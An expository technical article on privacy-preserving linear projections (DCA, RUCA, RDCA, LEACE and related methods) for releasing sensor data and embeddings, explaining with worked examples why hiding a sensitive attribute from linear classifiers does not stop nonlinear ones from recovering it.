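# Hiding sensitive attributes with linear projections, and what nonlinear classifiers can still recover

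## The release problem and the question it raises

Compressive privacy and concept erasure are two families of methods for releasing data about people so that recipients can predict one thing from it but not another. Both rely mainly on linear projection, which keeps some directions of the data and discards the rest.

The usual example is a phone app that sends accelerometer and gyroscope readings to a server, where software works out whether the owner is walking, climbing stairs or lying down. The owner wants that service, but people move differently, so the same readings can also show whose phone it is. Filipowicz, Chanyaswad and Kung (2017), in *Desensitized RDCA Subspaces for Compressive Privacy in Machine Learning*, used recordings of 19 people doing six activities. Before any protection was applied, a classifier identified the activity correctly 97.62% of the time and the person 69.67%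 of the time. Random guessing would identify the person 5.26% of the time. *Privacy on the Fly* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks can also tell men from women, and children from adults, almost perfectly from the raw signal, which third-party apps can read through standard Android and iOS interfaces.

The second example is a hospital that wants other centres to train diagnostic models on its scans, and sends them embeddings instead of the images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a large pretrained network computes from an input. It is smaller than the image and takes less computation to train on, but it also contains much information besides the diagnosis. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, took embeddings of brain scans from five networks, none of them trained to detect sex,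 and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict the patient's sex from each network's embeddings. Its accuracy, averaged over the two sexes so that chance is 50%, ranged from 68% to 95% depending on the network.

### The parties

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three parties to a hospital release, and the same roles apply to the phone. The custodian holds the original vectors X, knows the sensitive attribute S and the task label Y for its own records, and publishes treated vectors R. The honest recipient gets R, with Y for some records, and trains a model to predict Y. The adversary gets the same R and wants to infer S.

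| | Phone | Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, original vector | 561 numbers computed from motion signals | embedding of a scan |
| Y, permitted task | activity | diagnosis |
| S, sensitive attribute | which person | for instance, sex |
| Where the adversary learns some values of S | users who have given their names | the adversary's own patients |

Most of the threat comes from the last row. He and colleagues assume that the adversary knows S for some of the released records, trains a classifier on those, and applies it to the others. This is a modest assumption, because a clinic that takes part in the data sharing has its own patients' files. The adversary does not need to know how the custodian treated the data, because the training examples have gone through the same treatment. The custodian also cannot control which classifier the adversary picks.

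Which label is secret depends on the application. *Ratio Utility and Cost Analysis for Privacy Preserving Subspace Projection* (Al, Wan and Kung, 2017) starts with a phone that uses sensor readings to recognise its owner in the background. Recognising the owner is the permitted task, and the owner's activity is the secret.

### Vectors, projections and averages

A vector is a list of numbers, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one axis per number. A linear projection turns a vector of M numbers into K new ones, each a weighted sum of the old:

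R = WᵀX

Here W is a matrix with M rows and K columns. Each column is a direction in the original space, and the matching entry of R measures how far X extends along it. When K is smaller than M, the projection loses information, because two people whose vectors differ only at right angles to every column of W get the same R.

Concept erasure usually takes the opposite route and removes a few directions while keeping everything else. To remove a single direction g, a vector of length one, the custodian subtracts from X its component along g:

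R = X − (g·X)g

R still has M entries but no longer varies along g. This operation is also multiplication by a matrix, and W denotes the matrix in both cases.

These methods use averages to choose the directions. The mean of a class is the average vector of its members, such as the average of one phone user's readings. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when they have no straight-line trend. Means and covariances take little computation and lead to problems that a computer can solve exactly. However, they describe the data only partly, since two groups can have the same mean and still be very different.

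### What a curved boundary can see

Suppose each released record has two numbers, so we can plot it as a point on a plane. The records with S = 0 lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and an equal number with S = 1 lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Both groups have their mean at that centre.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and compares it with a threshold, so its boundary is a straight line. On this sheet it has little to work with. Whichever way the line faces, the weighted sum ranks a random outer point above a random inner point exactly half the time. Logistic regression, the commonest linear classifier, would settle on the same constant guess for every record. (A straight line is not quite useless here. One that just touches the inner circle has 39% of the outer points beyond it and no inner ones, and a rule built on that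 line is right about 70% of the time. Standard training does not look for it, because the losses that training minimises are lowest at the constant guess.)

A nonlinear classifier can use a curved boundary, and on this sheet a circle of radius 2 separates the groups without error. Two kinds of nonlinear classifier recur in the literature. The first is the support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, or RBF SVM, which compares a new point r with stored training points rᵢ. Each stored point adds exp(−γ‖r − rᵢ‖²), multiplied by a learned weight, to the score for its own group. This contribution shrinks with distance at a rate set by γ, so a new point near the outer circle is assigned to the outer group. The second is a small neural network, which computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero and adds the results using learned weights. Each sum puts one fold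 in the network's output surface, and a handful of folds can form a polygonal boundary around the inner circle. Ordinary machine-learning software includes both classifiers, so a custodian has to expect their use.

### Chance level and AUROC

Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of the best guess that ignores R. It is the share of the largest class. For 19 equally common people it is one in 19, the 5.26% above, but it can be very high when one class is much more common than the others. In the chest radiographs that He and colleagues study, 1,423 of 19,237 images show a chest tube, so someone who always answers "no tube" is right 93% of the time without learning anything about any patient.

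The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this trouble. The classifier gives every record a score s. Draw one record with the attribute (R₊) and one without it (R₋), both at random. The AUROC is the probability that the first scores higher, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr[s(R₊) > s(R₋)] + ½ Pr[s(R₊) = s(R₋)]

A score unrelated to S gets 0.5, however common the attribute is, and a perfect ranking gets 1. On this scale, Song and colleagues found 0.979 for gender in recordings of 24 people carrying an iPhone 6s, and 0.972 for distinguishing children from adults among 1,875 people playing mobile games.

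An AUROC measures how well one particular score predicts S. On the sheet with the two circles, every linear score gets 0.5, and distance from the centre gets 1. To audit a release, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, on released vectors with known S and report how well it predicts S on other records. A probe that performs at chance gives little evidence about whether a different classifier could recover S.

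### What the problem leaves out

Hiding S is a different goal from preventing reconstruction, which is the recovery of X itself. *Compressed Regression* (2007) describes an earlier argument that random projections protect privacy because recovering X from R means solving a linear system with fewer equations than unknowns, so nobody can determine the exact values. The argument is sound, but S may be a single yes-or-no value that one of the K numbers fully preserves. Differential privacy limits how much the output of a randomised procedure can depend on any one person's record. As He and colleagues note, it permits conclusions about a person that follow from population-level statistics. It also does not single out any attribute for protection.

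### Two lines of research

Compressive privacy comes from Sun-Yuan Kung's group at Princeton, which published most of its founding papers between 2015 and 2017, some with funding from a privacy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Kung (2017), in *Compressive Privacy*, argues that data owners should control what they release, and he explains how using the standard characters of cryptography. Alice owns the data, Bob is the intended user and Eve is the intruder. Encryption gives Bob a key and keeps it from Eve, but keys leak, and so do servers that hold decrypted data. Kung proposes that Alice use dimension reduction to produce a version of the data that serves Bob's purpose but is hard to use for anything else, even if Eve obtains it. Kung, Chanyaswad and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PCA/DCA learning methods for compressive privacy*, compare two ways to do this. Principal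 component analysis keeps the directions that best allow the original data to be reconstructed, whereas discriminant component analysis keeps those that best separate labelled classes. A custodian who can find the directions that separate the classes of Y can use the same algebra to find those that separate the classes of S, and avoid them.

Concept erasure began with a worry about fairness. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which assign each word a vector (here of 300 numbers) based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Arithmetic on these vectors completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between ten pairs of words such as "she" and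 "he", found the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among them, and removed it from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that words with similar gender stereotypes were still close together after this treatment. An RBF SVM trained on 1,000 of the treated vectors recovered the original gender association of 4,000 other words with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% without the treatment.

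Later authors made more careful claims. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call vectors guarded with respect to a class of classifiers when no classifier in that class predicts the attribute better than guessing its most common value, and they claim protection only against linear classifiers. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when a closely related condition, linear guardedness, holds. The hospital release of He and colleagues combines the two lines of work by using a method built for fairness to keep a secret from an adversary.

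### The question

Al and colleagues want a recipient to predict Y from R about as well as from X. For S, their aim is that "any classifier achieves poor performance, ideally as poor as random guessing". Their method, RUCA, chooses W using the between-class scatter of S, a matrix that measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average. The method therefore controls only averages, although the aim covers every classifier. Filipowicz and colleagues go further, claiming that a malicious party cannot use the treated data to classify a user under the private label, even if the server leaks those data.

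The two circles are an extreme case. Both groups have the same average, so the between-class scatter of S is exactly zero and RUCA's privacy term has no effect, yet an RBF SVM can easily recover S. At the other extreme, the classes of S differ only in their averages, and a projection that makes the averages equal removes all the information a classifier could use, whether linear or nonlinear. Sensor readings and embeddings presumably lie somewhere between these cases, and a custodian cannot work out where from the algebra.

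Protection against linear classifiers does not generally carry over to nonlinear ones, and recent work on concept erasure starts from this point. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, write that the field aims to protect against all adversaries but that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear ones. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, say that a nonlinear probe can readily recover the attribute after linear erasure. For a custodian with a particular data set to release, though, it is more useful to know how much of S a good nonlinear probe still recovers from R, and how much of Y they would have to give up to stop it.

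## Computing a projection that keeps the task and suppresses the attribute

To release K numbers per record, a custodian has to choose the K columns of W. The compressive-privacy methods choose them by comparing variances along each candidate direction, which leads to an eigenvalue problem.

### Scatter matrices

Suppose the custodian holds N training records x₁, …, x_N with mean μ, and knows Y and S for each of them. The total scatter adds up the squared deviations of the records from the mean, in matrix form:

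C = Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The between-class scatter of the task does the same after replacing every record by the average of its class. If class c of Y has N_c members with average μ_c, then

B_Y = Σ_c N_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

The within-class scatter V_Y measures how far the records lie from the average of their own class:

V_Y = Σ_c Σ_(i in c) (xᵢ − μ_c)(xᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

These two parts add up to the total, so C = B_Y + V_Y. Grouping the same records by S gives B_S and V_S, and again C = B_S + V_S.

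If the custodian releases only the number wᵀX, for some direction w, then wᵀCw is the sum of that number's squared deviations from its mean, and wᵀB_Yw is the part of the sum that comes from differences between the averages of the Y classes. The ratio wᵀB_Yw / wᵀCw is the share of the number's variance that Y accounts for, between 0 and 1. The custodian wants this share to be high for Y and low for S.

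### One family of eigenvalue problems

Al and colleagues treat three methods as variants of one calculation. Each looks for directions that maximise wᵀB_Yw relative to some denominator wᵀDw, and they differ only in D:

| Method | Denominator matrix D |
| --- | --- |
| DCA (discriminant component analysis) | C + ρI |
| MDR (multiclass discriminant ratio) | B_S + ρI |
| RUCA (ratio utility and cost analysis) | C + pB_S + ρI |

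Here I is the identity matrix, ρ is a small positive number called the ridge term, and p is the privacy weight. At the direction where the ratio peaks its derivative is zero, which gives

B_Y w = λ D w

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. Each solution w is a candidate column of W, and its λ is the value of the ratio it achieves, so the custodian keeps the K solutions with the largest λ. In Python, `scipy.linalg.eigh(B_Y, D)` returns the solutions in ascending order of λ, so the columns to keep are the last K. Every DCA direction is a weighted sum of the training vectors. *A compressive multi-kernel method for privacy-preserving machine learning* (2021) uses this property to work with an N-by-N matrix instead of an M-by-M one, which helps when there are more features than records.

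DCA does not use S. MDR, which Diamantaras and Kung introduced in *Data privacy protection by kernel subspace projection and generalized eigenvalue decomposition* (2016), compares the two between-class scatters directly and has no setting for how much weight to give privacy. RUCA adds that setting, p. Because C already contains B_S, RUCA's denominator (leaving out the ridge) equals V_S + (1 + p)B_S. DCA, which is the case p = 0, therefore still counts the spread between the averages of S once, as ordinary noise, while RUCA with p = 16 counts it 17 times. For several sensitive attributes, the custodian adds a between-class scatter term to the denominator for each, with its own weight.

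### A worked example

Suppose each record has two features and K = 1. Y and S each have two equally common classes, the overall mean is zero, and we divide all scatters by N. The class means are a = (0.5, 0) and −a for Y, and b = (0.3, 0.4) and −b for S. C is the identity matrix, so every direction has variance 1, and we ignore the ridge.

Then B_Y = aaᵀ and B_S = bbᵀ, and the RUCA equation becomes

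a(a·w) = λ(I + p bbᵀ)w

The left side always points along a, so w must be a vector that (I + p bbᵀ) turns into a multiple of a. Trying w = a − cb gives

(I + p bbᵀ)(a − cb) = a + [p(a·b) − c(1 + p‖b‖²)]b

The bracket has to vanish. Since a·b = 0.15 and ‖b‖² = 0.25, this happens when c = 0.15p/(1 + 0.25p), and so

w ∝ a − [0.15p/(1 + 0.25p)] b

The method starts from a, the direction that separates the classes of the task Y, and subtracts some of b, the direction that separates the classes of the attribute S, to get w. When w is scaled to length one, a·w is the distance, in standard deviations, from the overall mean to each class average of Y, and b·w is the same distance for S. These distances are the gaps in the table.

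| Privacy weight p | Direction w | Task gap | Privacy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (DCA) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.99, −0.10) | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 4 | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 16 | (0.88, −0.47) | 0.44 | 0.074 |
| very large | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.40 | 0 |

Increasing p from 0 to 4 removes about 40% of the privacy gap and loses only 4% of the task gap, while removing the last 0.074 of the privacy gap loses a further 9% of the task gap. If the released number were normally distributed with the same variance in both classes of S, the adversary's AUROC would fall from 0.67 at p = 0 to 0.54 at p = 16 and 0.50 in the limit. Without that assumption, the privacy gap does not determine what a nonlinear classifier can recover.

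The result depends on the angle between a and b. If they are perpendicular, DCA already hides the averages of S and p has no effect. If they are parallel, a − cb is a multiple of a at every finite p, so RUCA always returns the same direction. λ gets smaller, but the released number changes only in scale, which the adversary can undo. A custodian who increases p and looks only at the formula could miss this, so computing b·w at unit variance for the returned direction is a useful check.

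There is no formula for choosing p, and Al and colleagues leave a method for doing so to future work. One alternative is to fix the amount of privacy, which then determines the weight. *A Compressive Privacy approach to Generalized Information Bottleneck and Privacy Funnel problems* (2018) poses the choice as two constrained problems and solves them by an iterative search. Song, Wang and Tay (2018), in *Compressive Privacy for a Linear Dynamical System*, minimise the recipient's estimation error while requiring the adversary's error to stay above a threshold. They work with sensor streams, where the threshold must also hold for future time steps because a permitted quantity measured now can help to predict a private one later.

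### The ridge term and the number of columns

The ridge term ρ keeps the denominator of the ratio away from zero. If two features are exact copies, their difference has no variance and C has no inverse. If they are near copies, their difference has a tiny variance, so a chance difference between class averages in the training data can make its ratio large. Adding ρ to every direction's denominator lowers the ranking of such directions. The scatters are sums over records, so a fixed ρ has less effect as N grows.

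The numerator limits the number of useful directions. If Y has L classes, B_Y is built from the L deviations μ_c − μ. These sum to zero when weighted by class size, so any one of them is determined by the others. B_Y therefore has rank at most L − 1, and at most L − 1 directions have λ above zero. A yes-or-no diagnosis gives at most one useful direction, and six activities give at most five.

Al and colleagues use exactly L − 1 columns for their main comparisons. To get more columns, they add a second small ridge, ρ′I, to B_Y, so that the software can rank the remaining directions too. These extra columns contain essentially no difference between the task averages. The second ridge favours directions in which the data vary little, but low variance alone does not protect the attribute, because an adversary can scale the values up.

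A larger K may still help the honest recipient if the classes of Y differ in ways that their averages do not show, but it also gives the adversary more information. In the example above, K = 2 would release two numbers from which anyone could solve for both original features, so p would make no difference. When Al and colleagues add columns one at a time, they stop once the new ones mainly help to predict S. A custodian can check this only by training a probe at each step.

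### Whether RUCA becomes MDR at large weights

Al and colleagues remark that RUCA becomes MDR when p is very large, because the term pB_S then dominates the denominator. This is true only along directions where B_S is above zero. B_S has low rank for the same reason as B_Y. If S has two classes, B_S is zero along every direction perpendicular to the line between their averages, and a large p pushes the method towards those directions. There, RUCA's denominator is wᵀCw + ρ‖w‖² however large p is, and MDR's is only ρ‖w‖². So RUCA still favours directions where Y accounts for a large *share* of the variance, while MDR favours those where the task averages are far apart in absolute terms, however noisy the projected value is.

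The difference between MDR and RUCA does not show in the two-feature example, because C is the identity and wᵀCw equals ‖w‖², but it appears once the features have different variances. Suppose S affects only a third feature, and the first two are uncorrelated. Feature 1 has variance 100 and task averages of ±2, and feature 2 has variance 2 and task averages of ±1. MDR, with a small ridge, weights the features in proportion to their averages and releases 2x₁ + x₂. Its task gap is 5/√402, or 0.25 standard deviations. RUCA at a large weight divides each average by the variance first and releases 0.02x₁ + 0.5x₂, whose task gap is 0.73. The privacy gap is zero for both. Changing the units of feature 1 would also change what MDR releases but, apart from the small effect of the ridge, would not change what RUCA releases.

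Al and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When the permitted task was to recognise the phone's owner and the secret was one of six activities, RUCA's accuracy on the task barely changed between p = 10 (59.06%) and p = 1,000 (59.03%). MDR's was lower, at 52.57%, and it also hid the activity less well: the activity could be recognised with 73.46% accuracy, against 69.81% for RUCA. With six activities, B_S is zero along at least 556 of the 561 dimensions, so the two methods can produce very different projections. A custodian who wants the limit of strong privacy should use RUCA with a large p, or transform the data so that C is the identity before applying MDR.

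### Removing the attribute's directions and keeping the rest

Ridge discriminant component analysis (RDCA) is DCA under another name. Filipowicz and colleagues use it to find the directions to remove. They put S in the numerator instead of Y, so the top directions are those that best separate the sensitive classes, then discard these and project the data onto the rest. For 19 people and 561 features, the method discards 18 directions and keeps 543. They call the discarded part the privacy signal subspace and the kept part the privacy noise subspace.

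The kept directions all have λ = 0, which means that B_S w = 0. They are simply the directions perpendicular to every difference between the class averages of S. C and ρ affect the order of the discarded directions but have no influence on which space remains, so a custodian could compute this release from the class averages alone. (If the software also adds a ridge to B_S, as *A compressive multi-kernel method* does in its version of DCA, the averages end up close together but not exactly equal.)

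The safe procedure is to build R from the trailing eigenvectors. If the custodian instead subtracts the component of X along the top direction w₁, some difference between the averages generally remains, because the discarded directions are generalized eigenvectors and are usually not perpendicular to the kept ones. When S has two classes, w₁ is proportional to (C + ρI)⁻¹b, but only removing b itself makes the averages equal.

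In the two-feature example, RDCA discards b and keeps the only perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), which RUCA also reaches at very large p. The two releases are very different in high dimensions. With six activities as the task, RUCA releases five numbers and RDCA releases 543. Computing RDCA does not require Y, so one release can serve many tasks, including ones not yet thought of. However, RDCA removes only differences in averages and passes on nearly everything else about X. *Collaborative PCA/DCA learning methods for compressive privacy* links the noise subspace to how well the original data can be recovered, and a recipient of 543 of the 561 dimensions is close to having the original. This release gives a nonlinear adversary much more information than RUCA's five numbers.

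### Projections that ignore S

Papers in this field usually compare their methods with two simpler ones, principal component analysis and random projection. Principal component analysis can be written as the same kind of ratio, with C in the numerator and the identity in the denominator, so it keeps the directions of largest variance whatever causes that variance. Random projection fills W with random numbers. It roughly preserves the distances between records, which is why many classifiers still work afterwards. However, Al, Yagli and Kung (2020) point out in *Privacy Enhancing Machine Learning via Removal of Unwanted Dependencies* that it does not distinguish between wanted and unwanted correlations.

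In the example, C is the identity, so all directions are equally good for principal component analysis. A direction drawn at random gives a root-mean-square gap of 0.35 for both the task and the attribute, since a and b have the same length. With M features instead of two and C still the identity, K random directions keep on average a fraction K/M of the squared gap for both. A random projection from 561 dimensions to five would thus hide the averages of both S and Y quite well.

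### Choosing the projection against a trained adversary

All the methods above that use S measure privacy by scatter, and scatter corresponds to a particular adversary. Al, Yagli and Kung consider one who predicts the class of S from R by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. They show that the lowest loss this adversary can reach is

constant − tr[(C_R + ρI)⁻¹ B_(S,R)]

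where C_R and B_(S,R) are the total and between-class scatter of the released vectors, the classes are suitably coded as numbers, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A release with little privacy scatter, relative to its total scatter, is one on which the best ridge regression does badly. Nothing in the formula refers to an adversary who draws curved boundaries.

Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, makes the adversary explicit and lets the designer choose it. The custodian picks a filter (W, or a neural network in its place) to minimise

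−(lowest loss of the adversary on S) + t × (lowest loss of the recipient on Y)

where t sets the importance of the task. If the filter is linear and both parties use least squares, this reduces to an ordinary eigenvalue problem, and in the two-feature example W is the eigenvector of bbᵀ − t aaᵀ with the smallest eigenvalue. With t = 1 the task gap is 0.47 and the privacy gap 0.16, exactly what RUCA gives at p = 5. This is no coincidence. With two features and K = 1 there is only an angle to choose, and the two methods move along the same arc with different dials.

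For other losses, Hamm alternates between two steps. The first trains the adversary and the recipient as well as possible with the filter fixed. The second holds them fixed and adjusts the filter slightly to raise the adversary's loss and lower the recipient's. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the trained adversary as fixed while computing the adjustment, provided that its best response is unique, as it is for regularised logistic regression. For neural networks the procedure is a heuristic, and even with linear filters and linear classifiers it may stop at a suboptimal solution. Hamm initialises the linear filter by solving an eigenvalue problem that is essentially MDR with a ridge on both sides.

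This approach is flexible because the designer can train the filter against the kind of classifier the adversary is expected to use. But the filter protects against the adversaries used in training, which in Hamm's experiments are logistic regressions, even when the filter itself is a neural network. Hamm also bounds how much worse a filter may do on new records than on the training data. For linear filters and classifiers with bounded coefficients, the bound is 4(1 + t)αr/√N, where r is the largest length of a vector and α is 1 for logistic regression. With Hamm's setting of t = 10, vectors of length at most 1 and 10,000 records, the bound is 0.44. An adversary who can only guess at an evenly split yes-or-no attribute has a loss of 0.69, so the bound allows considerable leakage. It also applies only to the chosen family of classifiers.

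*Understanding Compressive Adversarial Privacy* (Chen, Kairouz and Rajagopal, 2018) does not use a task label. The custodian compresses X to k numbers and expands these back to the original format, choosing the matrix that maximizes a least-squares attacker's loss while keeping the total squared distortion below a bound γ. Limiting the matrix's rank to k makes the problem hard, so the paper replaces that limit with a penalty on the sum of the matrix's singular values, which makes the problem convex, and adjusts the penalty until the matrix has rank k. The bound γ cannot be arbitrarily small, because any compression to k numbers causes a distortion of at least the sum of the squares of the data's singular values beyond the k largest. This formulation suits a custodian who does not know what recipients will do with the data, but the distortion bound also makes the custodian preserve detail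 that no recipient needs.

Chen and colleagues tested the linear version on electricity readings, with the floor area of the house as the secret, and their result shows how a weak attacker can make data look more private than it is. On the original 23 features, a linear regression explained 80% of the variance in floor area with a typical error of 0.039, which implies that guessing the average would give an error of about 0.09. After compression to rank 4, the regression explained essentially none of the variance, but its error was 67,000. An attacker can always guess the average, so an error this large points to an unstable regression, probably because 23 columns of rank 4 are redundant. A ridge term would have stabilized the regression, but the reported result doesn't show how much the attacker would then have recovered.

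Chen and colleagues also build a nonlinear version, in which one neural network compresses face images while another is trained to predict gender from the result. With the loosest distortion budget, the second network's predictions were no better than chance. Because this kind of training may reach more than one equilibrium, they also estimate the mutual information between the release and the secret, which requires no attacker and is zero only when the two are independent. For the faces, the estimate fell from 0.249 to between 0.012 and 0.017 at that budget. For the electricity data, it fell from 2.150 to 0.995 at rank 18, where a linear regression attacker explained only about 1% of the variance. Such estimates are rough in many dimensions, but this one suggests that the release still contained a lot of information about floor area that the regression had missed.

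## What the projection guarantees, and what it leaves to a nonlinear classifier

A theorem about linear predictors explains how the electricity release of Chen and colleagues could still contain much information about floor area when a linear regression could not recover it. The theorem also establishes exactly what a privacy scatter of zero guarantees.

### Zero privacy scatter means equal averages

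Write m_c for the average released vector in class c of S, and m for the overall average. Projecting a class average gives the same result as averaging the projected members, so m_c = Wᵀμ_c. The between-class scatter of the release is therefore

B_(S,R) = WᵀB_S W = Σ_c N_c (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

The matrix's diagonal entries add up to Σ_c N_c ‖m_c − m‖². No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every class has the same average. In that case, the whole matrix is zero. As with the two circles, nothing else about the classes affects whether the matrix is zero.

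### The equivalence theorem

*LEACE* proves that linear predictors of S can do no better than a constant guess exactly when R has the same average in every class of S. The theorem covers predictors of the form f(r) = Ar + d, which output one score per class, and losses L(f(r), s) that are convex in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error, the log loss of logistic regression and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. A constant guess is the case A = 0, where the scores do not depend on R.

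The theorem says that these conditions are equivalent:

- All classes of S have the same mean in R.
- Every entry of R has zero covariance with every class indicator (a variable that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everyone else).
- No linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
- Every linear function of R has the same average in every class of S.

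The proof that equal means imply guardedness takes one application of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Split the expected loss by class, apply the inequality within each class, and then replace each m_c by the common mean m:

E[L(AR + d, S)] = Σ_c Pr(S = c) E[L(AR + d, c) | S = c]

≥ Σ_c Pr(S = c) L(Am_c + d, c)

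= Σ_c Pr(S = c) L(Am + d, c)

The last line is the loss from giving every record the same scores, Am + d. So for any linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well. A linear predictor can do no better on the real records than it would if each record were replaced by the average of its class, and here all classes have the same average.

For the converse, it is enough to find one convex loss under which unequal means help the adversary, and log loss will do. Take two classes, coded 0 and 1, with a share q of the records in class 1. The best constant guess gives every record the probability q. If the adversary now adds a small weight vector to this guess, the loss changes at a rate given by

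E[(q − S)R] = −Cov(S, R) = −q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)

If the means differ, this gradient is nonzero, and a small step in the direction m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss. A constant guess can therefore be optimal only if the means are equal. *LEACE* gives the same argument for any number of classes. The link to covariance follows because the covariance of an entry of R with the indicator of class c equals Pr(S = c) times the difference between that entry's mean in class c and its overall mean.

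When the secret is a number, such as floor area, rather than a class, its covariance with the features is zero exactly when no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under squared error. This equivalence does not hold for every convex loss.

### What the guarantee does not count

Accuracy is not a convex loss, because each prediction counts only as right or wrong, so the guarantee does not cover it even for linear classifiers. Suppose R is a single number. In class 0, R is 1 for 90% of records and −9 for the other 10%, and in class 1 the signs are reversed. Both classes have mean zero, so R is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "class 0 if R is positive" is right 90% of the time, and R used as a score for class 0 has an AUROC of 0.81.

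Logistic regression will not find that rule. Any slope that lowers the loss on the many small values raises it on the few large ones, and the two effects cancel exactly at the constant guess. A decision tree with one split would find the rule. The theorem thus limits only what an adversary can learn by fitting a linear model with a convex loss. It does not rule out a straight boundary that separates the classes better than chance, or a linear score with an AUROC other than 0.5.

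### RUCA's penalty as a soft constraint

Applied to a projection, the theorem says that R = WᵀX is linearly guarded exactly when W sends every difference between the class averages of S to zero:

WᵀB_S W = 0

Concept erasure imposes this as a constraint, and the LEACE formula gives the linear map that satisfies it while changing X least. RUCA uses the same matrix as a penalty. Al and colleagues maximise the task scatter tr(WᵀB_Y W) while holding Wᵀ(C + pB_S + ρI)W fixed at the identity, so privacy scatter counts towards the fixed total with an extra weight of p. For any finite p, the method will keep some privacy scatter if doing so gains enough task scatter.

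When Y and S have two classes each, one can write down how much it accepts. Let B_Y = aaᵀ and B_S = bbᵀ, as in the worked example, and let D = C + ρI. The RUCA direction is w = (D + p bbᵀ)⁻¹a, up to scale, and

b·w = bᵀD⁻¹a / (1 + p bᵀD⁻¹b)

Raising p increases the denominator, but no finite p makes the fraction zero. The averages of S are equal only if bᵀD⁻¹a is already zero, in which case plain DCA also makes them equal. In the worked example, the formula gives 0.15/(1 + 0.25p). MDR has a similar limitation because its ridge term keeps the averages slightly apart.

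So a finite privacy weight does not, in general, achieve even linear guardedness. At p = 16 the remaining gap in the example was 0.074 standard deviations, and the best logistic regression would lower its log loss from 0.693 to about 0.690. Many custodians would accept that. Those who want exact linear guardedness can first use RDCA to remove the differences between the class averages of S, and then run DCA on what remains. If some difference between the task averages survives the first step, this gives the limit that RUCA approaches as p grows, without a weight to choose. The averages are still exactly equal only in the records used to compute W, as He and colleagues point out for linear erasers.

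### When equal averages stop every classifier

In *Data privacy protection by kernel subspace projection*, Diamantaras and Kung define privacy protection as preventing any classification algorithm from performing well on the sensitive task. Their criterion, MDR, measures only averages, which is enough for a certain kind of data.

Suppose R has a normal (Gaussian) distribution within each class of S, with the same covariance matrix Σ in every class. A mean and a covariance matrix determine a normal distribution, so if W makes the means equal, R has the same distribution in every class. R is then independent of S, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can predict S from R better than a constant guess.

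Partial protection carries over as well. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is ½ plus half this distance. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, quote a formula for the distance between two normal distributions with a common covariance matrix. From it, the best accuracy is

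Φ(Δ/2), where Δ² = (m₁ − m₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A linear classifier reaches this accuracy, so a neural network gains nothing. In the worked example, RUCA would lower the best accuracy of *any* adversary from 62% at p = 0 to 53% at p = 16, and to 50% in the limit. The scatter penalty then does everything its designers hoped for.

It is enough that the classes of S differ only in their averages, whatever the shape of their distribution, so normality is not strictly necessary. This condition applies to R rather than X, so class differences in directions that W discards do not matter. Released numbers that sum many weakly related features are often close to normal, but the construction of W does not ensure that they have the same variance in every class.

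### How much the theory of compressive privacy assumes

The information-theoretic case for compressive privacy relies heavily on the assumption of normality. Kung describes this assumption as vital because it makes the amount of information a logarithmic function of variance and lets the optimal projection be found by solving an eigenvalue problem. In this theory, the task and the secret are linear functions of X.

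Kung's example is a couple with incomes x₁ and x₂, whose variances are 8 and 10 and whose covariance is −6. Bob should learn the total, and Eve should not learn the difference. The total has variance 6, the difference has variance 30, and their covariance is 8 − 10 = −2. Knowing the exact total would reduce the variance of the difference from 30 to 30 − 2²/6, or 29.3. For normal data, the total leaks 0.016 bits about the difference, and no attack can extract more.

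If the incomes are jointly normal, using 8x₁ + 7x₂ removes the leak. This number has zero covariance with the difference between the incomes, so it is independent of that difference, and it still accounts for 98% of the variance of the total. But real incomes are not negative, so they can't be normally distributed, and zero covariance no longer guarantees independence. If 8x₁ + 7x₂ equals t, neither income can be above t/7, so the two cannot differ by more than t/7. Eve can therefore infer from a small t that the difference is small, even though a linear regression would still find no relationship.

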